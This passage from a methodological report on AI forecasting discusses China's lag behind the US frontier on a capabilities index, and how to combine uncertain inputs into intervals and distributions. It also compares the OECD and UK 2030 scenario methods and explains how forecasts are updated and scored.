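LEAP includes many forecasts about the United States. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. The median superforecaster expected 8%, and the median member of the public expected 12%. Experts also expected AI to use 7% of the country's electricity in 2030.

Forecasts of China's lag in AI need different panellists from LEAP's. LEAP draws its company experts partly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Nvidia, and its policy experts largely from Western institutes. These people may know a lot about the American frontier, but most have not worked inside Chinese laboratories. The panel should include people who read Chinese technical papers, former employees of Chinese AI companies, and analysts who follow memory chips and chip factories. Chip analysts can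 forecast the chip stock, while people who test models forecast the lag.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) lists security and geopolitics among LEAP's recent subjects, so that round's results are a natural place to look for expert medians on China. The public platform Metaculus has a more direct question, *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), about the American lead on several benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Its page has shown only 11 forecasters, too few for the spread to mean much. The question also compares the United States with every other country, so a model that counts as British could shorten the lead without any progress in China.

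Broader surveys are less useful here. In late 2025, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked nearly 450 geostrategists and other foresight specialists about the next ten years. According to its *Global Foresight 2036*, the futures they pointed to included China overtaking the United States economically and AI matching or surpassing human abilities, but neither is a forecast of which country will have better AI.

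Survey results can also depend on where respondents come from. In the 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI decades earlier than those who had studied in North America. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person AI Impacts invited. If they had been half of the people invited, they would have made up 42% of the respondents, and the combined date would have been slightly too late. A forecaster can correct this by giving their answers more weight, but she should also publish each group's forecasts separately and record where people work now as well as where they studied.

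*China Rises in an Unstable World* (Swedish Institute of International Affairs, 2026) warns that censorship affects everything published in China, so nobody can be sure how far a Chinese scholar's articles reflect what he thinks. The study relies on academic articles and think-tank reports that seemed relatively free of propaganda. Officials whose ministry has set a target for 2030 also have a reason not to say publicly that it will probably be missed. Experts and officials might answer narrow questions more candidly if they trusted that their answers would be anonymous.

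Companies have reasons to slant their forecasts too. Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead in AI and another in which China competes near the frontier. It links the first to tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, both of which it campaigns for. The scenarios may be right, but a panel should treat them as one side's argument. Company statements are most useful when they go against the company's interest. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that DeepSeek, when it released V4, acknowledged trailing the best American models by about three to six months. A company gains little from admitting that it is behind, so the lag was probably at least three months. Outside estimates of seven or eight months suggest that DeepSeek still understated it.

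## Writing down the uncertainty through 2030

A forecaster who has a trend, an estimate of the lag and a panel's answers has to combine them into a statement that a planner can use and a grader can check. The arithmetic is easy, but she also has to decide whether her inputs are correlated. Many forecasters make this choice without noticing, and it can change the width of the final range almost threefold.

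### An illustrative forecast for one country

Take a country that follows the world frontier at some distance, as China does. On 3 September 2026 the frontier stood at 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The end of 2030 is 4.3 years later. If the frontier gains $g$ points a year and the country is $L$ years behind, the country's best model will then be where the frontier was $L$ years earlier, at a score of

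$$167+g\times(4.3-L)$$

Suppose the forecaster considers growth of 7, 14 or 21 points a year and a lag of 4, 8 or 24 months. For each input, she gives the middle value a weight of 50% and the other two 25% each. The middle growth rate is close to the recent trend, and the middle lag is close to recent estimates for China. The other values and all the weights are illustrative.

If growth and lag are independent, the probability of each combination is the product of its two weights.

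| Growth (points a year) | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 8 months | Lag of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 195 (6.25%) | 192 (12.5%) | 183 (6.25%) |
| 14 | 223 (12.5%) | 218 (25%) | 199 (12.5%) |
| 21 | 250 (6.25%) | 243 (12.5%) | 215 (6.25%) |

To find the median and the interval, she sorts the nine scores and adds up their probabilities from the bottom. The running total passes 10% at 192, 50% at 218 and 90% at 243, so her median is 218 and her 80% interval is 192 to 243. That interval contains 87.5% of the probability because there are only nine possible outcomes, and a finer grid would come closer to 80%.

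The country's forecast score depends more on growth than on the lag. With an eight-month lag, moving from slow to fast growth adds 51 points. With middling growth, moving from the longest lag to the shortest adds only about 23. More research into the lag would therefore do little to narrow the forecast, though it would help a planner who cares about the gap between the two countries.

### When growth and lag move together

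Slow growth and a long lag each have a 25% chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 6.25%. That chance would be 25% if slow growth always came with a long lag, and zero if it never did. The table shows how much the relationship between the two matters.

| How growth and lag relate | Country's score, 80% interval | Points behind the frontier, 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 192 to 243 | 5 to 28 |
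| Fast growth always comes with a long lag | 195 to 218 | 2 to 42 |
| Fast growth always comes with a short lag | 183 to 250 | 7 to 14 |

When fast growth comes with a long lag, the only possible scores are 195, 215 and 218, because the frontier moves quickly but the country falls further behind, and the two effects largely cancel. If the lag is short instead, the effects add up and the possible scores are 183, 218 and 250.

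The gap between the two countries equals growth multiplied by the lag, so it behaves in the opposite way. If fast growth comes with a long lag, a planner can be fairly confident about what the country's models will be able to do but can say almost nothing about how far behind they will be.

If AI progress is fast, China could well lag far behind the United States. If AI begins to do much of the research inside leading American companies, the companies with the most chips will gain the most, and export controls keep many of those chips out of China. Conversely, followers could catch up when the leaders run into difficulties. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a scenario called Slow Burn, in which progress slows after 2028 and the United States keeps only a narrow lead. The report suggests that slower progress could make China more likely to overtake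 the United States.

The opposite link is also plausible. Fast growth may come from methods that researchers publish, or that engineers can work out from a released model, which would speed up the follower too. A chip shortage could slow the frontier but slow the country with fewer chips even more. In Take-Off, the Government Office for Science's fastest scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and China is close behind the United States. China is near the frontier in both the slowest and the fastest of the British scenarios, so we should expect little agreement about the direction of the link.

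A forecaster who can't decide between the three rows of the table can weight them equally. Her 80% interval for the country's score is then 183 to 250. As with experts' ranges, averaging the ends of the three intervals would give too narrow a range, here 190 to 237.

Treating linked events as independent can also make a rare outcome look much rarer than it is. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, an outlook for European decision-makers, gives a 5% chance that AI capabilities will plateau over 36 months. One reason it gives is that four drivers of progress would have to stall at once: model design, AI agents, the automation of AI research, and robotics. If each driver had a 20% chance of stalling, the chance of all four stalling together would be about 0.16% if they were independent, but could be as high as 20% if a single cause could stop them all.

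The appliedAI Institute says that the drivers reinforce each other and that the only plausible path to a plateau is an outside shock, such as a geopolitical disruption. Such a shock could stop all four drivers. The institute's 5% estimate may still be sensible, but it should be based on the chance of such a shock.

### Wars, pauses and breakthroughs

The nine cells assume that growth and the lag each settle at a steady value. A war or a breakthrough would violate that assumption, and the effect on growth and the lag would depend on the event. A pause by American companies would lower growth and shorten the lag. Tighter export controls would mainly lengthen the lag, and a blockade of Taiwan could slow everyone. Giving each event its own branch is therefore better than adding a general allowance for shocks.

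Suppose the forecaster sees a 2% chance each year of a war that stops the country's progress, or about 8% over 4.3 years. In this branch, the country stays on its middle path until the end of 2027, then stops at a score of 176. She also gives a 5% chance to a breakthrough that raises frontier growth to 29 points a year, the recent rate reported for Anthropic's own models on its version of the index. If the country stays eight months behind the frontier, it reaches 272. The nine cells share the remaining 87%. These probabilities are illustrative too.

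| Country's score at the end of 2030 | Nine cells only | With both branches |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | 0% | 8% |
| Below 190 | 6% | 13% |
| Above 245 | 6% | 10% |
| Above 260 | 0% | 5% |

The median is still 218, so a reader who sees only the median can't tell that the forecaster considered a war. The 80% interval widens to 183–250, but the two new outcomes lie outside it. She should therefore state the branches separately, for example "an 8% chance that war halts progress, leaving the score near 176".

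She also has to avoid counting the same event twice. If she gave slow growth a 25% weight partly because a war might cause it, some of that weight belongs in the war branch. She can check for this by explaining in one sentence what would bring about each cell and branch.

### Widening the interval by past errors

People tend to give intervals that are too narrow, and a forecaster can use her record to correct this. For each past forecast, she divides the distance from her median to the outcome by the distance from her median to the end of her 80% interval on the same side. A ratio below 1 means the interval contained the outcome.

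Suppose the forecaster's ten past forecasts give ratios of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.7 and 2.5. Only six ratios are below 1, so only six outcomes fell inside her 80% intervals. Eight would have if each interval had been 1.4 times as wide, so she multiplies the width of her new interval by 1.4, which changes it from 192 to 243 into 182 to 253. For a quantity that grows multiplicatively, such as training compute, she should make these calculations with logarithms.

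Ten forecasts are too few to estimate the factor precisely, and the ECI is too new for anyone to have checked a four-year forecast of it. She will probably have to extrapolate from the errors of shorter forecasts. Suppose her one-year forecasts typically miss by 5 points. If the misses in different years are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical miss over 4.3 years is $5\times\sqrt{4.3}$, or about 10 points. If she has the growth rate wrong and misses by 5 points in the same direction every year, the total is about 21 points. A wrong growth rate is the bigger danger over four years, so the larger figure is usually safer.

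A forecaster's past errors already include some surprises. If her worst misses came from new export rules or an unexpected method, an interval widened to account for those misses already covers some of the events she would put in separate branches. She can use the wider interval for ordinary error and keep branches only for events unlike any in her record.

### From a single date to a full distribution

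The forecaster can publish the same calculation in several forms, and each of them leaves something out.

| Form | In the example | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Single number | A score of 218 | Whether 190 would surprise the forecaster |
| Single date | A score of 200 in September 2029 | How late it might be |
| Prediction interval | An 80% chance of 192 to 243 | Which values inside are likeliest, and how far outside the score could fall |
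| Full distribution | All nine scores with their probabilities | Why the forecaster chose those weights |
| Fan chart | A median and interval for each year | How one path moves from year to year |
| Conditional forecast | A median of 199 if the lag is two years | How likely a two-year lag is |
| Scenario without a probability | A story about slow growth and a long lag | Whether to prepare for it first |
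| Scenario with a probability | The same story, at 6% | What happens if events fall between the stories |

Single dates are particularly misleading, because delays can be much longer than early arrivals. In the example, the median date for a score of 200 is September 2029, but the 80% interval runs from November 2028 to January 2032, which is from about ten months early to more than two years late. A single date also omits the chance that the event never happens.

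A fan chart shows a forecast as bands that widen over time. The Bank of England has used them for inflation since 1996. For the illustrative country, the 80% band is 171 to 201 at the end of 2028, 185 to 222 a year later and 192 to 243 at the end of 2030. But the chart doesn't show whether a country that is slow in 2028 usually stays slow or usually catches up. Someone deciding whether to build a power station now or wait until 2028 needs to know this, because waiting is more useful if the 2028 score is a good predictor of the 2030 score.

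Conditional forecasts suit questions about policy, but readers can easily mistake them for claims about what the policy will cause. Suppose a forecaster expects a short lag if Washington loosens its export rules. She may think more American chips would help Chinese companies, or she may think Washington would loosen the rules only after Chinese chips had caught up. In the second case, loosening them early might shorten the lag much less. Nobody can grade the forecast if the rules don't change.

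### How the OECD and the British government built their scenarios

Two official sets of scenarios for AI in 2030 appeared in 2026, and neither gives probabilities. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote the OECD's set, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, after reviewing the literature and interviewing nine technical experts, and a larger expert group reviewed the drafts. They rated AI in each scenario on nine kinds of ability, from language to handling objects, using the OECD's five-point scales. They also extended trends in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

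| Scenario | Assumption about task length | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at twice the level observed in 2025 | Does some tasks that take people hours, with substantial help |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | Does well-defined tasks that take people hours or days |
| Progress Continues | The doubling time stays the same | Does many professional tasks on a computer that take people a month |
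| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks |

The date of the last scenario depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a figure Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. The scenario would arrive in 2027 if the reduction were 30%, in 2034 if it were 3%, and in 2037 if there were no acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues stop extending the trends once tasks reach a month in length, because they think the measure is no longer useful beyond that.

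The software figure for stalled progress went out of date almost at once. Hobbs and colleagues report that GPT-5 could complete 217-minute tasks half the time, so the figure, at twice that level, is a little over seven hours. They published in February 2026, and the Government Office for Science gives 12 hours for the best models that month. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level on this measure. The OECD's extrapolations are only illustrative and also cover six other kinds of task, so one outdated figure doesn't invalidate the whole scenario.

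The British scenarios cover much more than AI capability. For an earlier version in 2023, the Government Office for Science chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes for each, giving 32 combinations. It removed the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts took part in the project.

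For the June 2026 version, the office rewrote the evidence and added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, alongside capability, access to models, security, adoption and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each of the six. Slow Burn and Open Frontier assume slower progress, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy assume continued progress, and Take-Off assumes faster progress. The scenarios also link capability to adoption, generally assuming that more capable AI will be more widely used, but the office warns that this may be wrong if laws, costs or habits hold adoption back.

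All five scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. They are therefore conditional on the government doing nothing about AI before 2030, although it will certainly do something.

### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues say the future of AI is too uncertain to assign probabilities, although the experts they consulted mostly expected something between the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside the scope of its work, arguing that calculating probabilities doesn't help under deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unknown. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, considered adding likelihoods to its AI scenarios but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously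 and discuss the decisions that could lead to it.

These are reasonable concerns. Officials who see 5% next to a scenario may stop reading it, even if it describes a disaster. A scenario is also a detailed story, and each added detail makes it less likely. If a story contains ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. The British scenarios are also not mutually exclusive, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

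But people still judge some scenarios more likely than others when no probabilities are given. The Government Office for Science expects development of the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated in a few companies. This implies that Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is less likely than its other scenarios. The office's slowest scenario still has AI much more capable than today's, while the OECD includes one where progress largely stops. A reader who relied on the British scenarios alone could easily conclude that a plateau by 2030 is impossible.

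Readers also can't estimate probabilities by counting scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents will speed up AI research at least threefold. It discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It left out futures with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse because futures with misuse matter more to policymakers, not because the omitted futures were unlikely.

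Someone with a limited budget needs probabilities to decide how to spend it. Suppose a £10 million programme would prevent a £100 million loss, but only in the Take-Off scenario. The programme is worth paying for if Take-Off has a better than 10% chance, and a planner can't tell whether it does from scenarios without probabilities. The appliedAI Institute uses its probabilities in this way. It gives continued progress a 50% chance and accelerated progress 45%, then separates 19 measures that make sense in any case from others that depend on how fast AI improves. A committee of the National Academies found a similar problem with imprecision in the US Army, where virtually none of the methods for imagining the future produced results precise enough to guide research programmes.

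Forecasters can use probabilities even under deep uncertainty. A probability can express a judgement rather than a measured frequency, and forecasters can give a wide distribution when they know little. Deep uncertainty is a better argument against false precision, such as giving Take-Off a 23% chance instead of "between 10% and 35%", than against using probabilities at all.

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by attaching probabilities to ranges of a measured quantity and using the stories as illustrations. In the nine-cell example, the country's score has a 37.5% chance of being below 200, about a 44% chance of being between 200 and 230, and about a 19% chance of being higher. The ranges cover every possible score without overlapping, so the probabilities add up to 100%. The forecaster can then write a story for each range, and the forecast can still be right if a detail in the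 story is wrong. Scenarios without probabilities remain useful for finding plans that work in every case, because choosing such a plan doesn't depend on how likely each scenario is.

### Keeping the forecast up to date

A forecast for 2030 will be out of date within months unless someone updates it. The forecaster should decide in advance which signs would change the forecast. In the example, the clearest sign is the frontier's score at the end of 2027, which would be about 176, 185 or 194 under the three growth rates.

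Suppose the score is 190. The forecaster judges that this is thirty times as likely under either of the faster rates as under the slow one. She multiplies each weight by the likelihood of that score under its rate, then rescales the weights to total 100%. The weights for slow, middle and fast growth change from 25%, 50% and 25% to about 1%, 66% and 33%. Starting again from 190 with three years to go, her median for the country rises from 218 to 223 and her interval narrows to 204–239. She would update the weights on the lag in the same way, using new releases from the country's companies. Changes to export rules or a military crisis would affect the separate branches.

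The appliedAI Institute has published unusually detailed rules for revising its outlook. It plans to look for new developments every month, review its probabilities every quarter and revise the whole document every year. Some events trigger an extra review, including major harm from a failed AI system and a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. Its staff then have two weeks to gather evidence, and they publish an explanation if a probability moves by more than five percentage points.

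A trigger is useful only if someone can tell when it has happened. One of the appliedAI Institute's triggers is a METR task horizon above 24 hours. In May 2026 METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so nobody could then have said confidently whether AI had passed 24 hours. Another trigger is several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their code, which depends on what the companies choose to publish and how they count AI-written code.

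Each revision needs a dated entry that gives the old forecast, the new one and the reason for the change. The appliedAI Institute also numbers each version and promises to keep the old ones available. The entry should separate news about AI from changes in how AI is measured. An update to the ECI once raised a Chinese model's score by almost two points although the model had not changed. Without a note, a later reader could mistake that increase for progress.

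At the end of 2030, a grader can score the interval with a rule that rewards accuracy and narrowness. For an 80% interval, the score is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it, and lower is better. Like the Brier score, this rule gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

| Interval | Score if the outcome is 218 | Score if the outcome is 250 |
|---|---|---|
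| 195 to 218 | 23 | 343 |
| 192 to 243 | 51 | 121 |
| 183 to 250 | 67 | 67 |

The grader should score the first version of a forecast as well as the latest, because a forecast revised in November 2030 will be accurate whatever the forecaster believed in 2026. A simple rule, such as 14 points a year and a constant lag, also needs an interval so that the grader can compare it with the forecast. The grader can't learn much about calibration from one outcome, or from twenty forecasts about the same country if a single war could make them all wrong.

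### Common faults

A reader can often find the weak points of a published forecast without knowing much about AI.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Assuming independence without saying so | The forecaster gives ranges for growth and lag, then a final range, with nothing about how they relate |
| Counting only the scatter in the data | The interval is the one the software printed, and no war or change of policy would fit inside it |
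| Ignoring the forecast span | The range for 2030 is no wider than the range for 2027 |
| Contradictory probabilities | An 80% interval starts at 192, but the forecaster gives a 25% chance of a score below 190 |
| Counting an event twice | The slow-growth case and the war branch have the same explanation |
| Mixing scales | The starting score comes from one edition of an index and the growth rate from another |
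| Dropping a condition | Someone quotes a date for AGI without adding that it assumes AGI arrives this century |
| Treating a scenario as a forecast | A presentation takes a year from a story and gives no probability |
| Revising silently | The web page has a new date and nobody can find the old one |

If a forecaster can predict that her next revision will move the date earlier, she should move it now, so her revisions should go in both directions over time. Four in a row will go the same way by chance about one time in eight, so a short run means little. Ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in 500 times, and would strongly suggest that she is reacting too slowly to the evidence.
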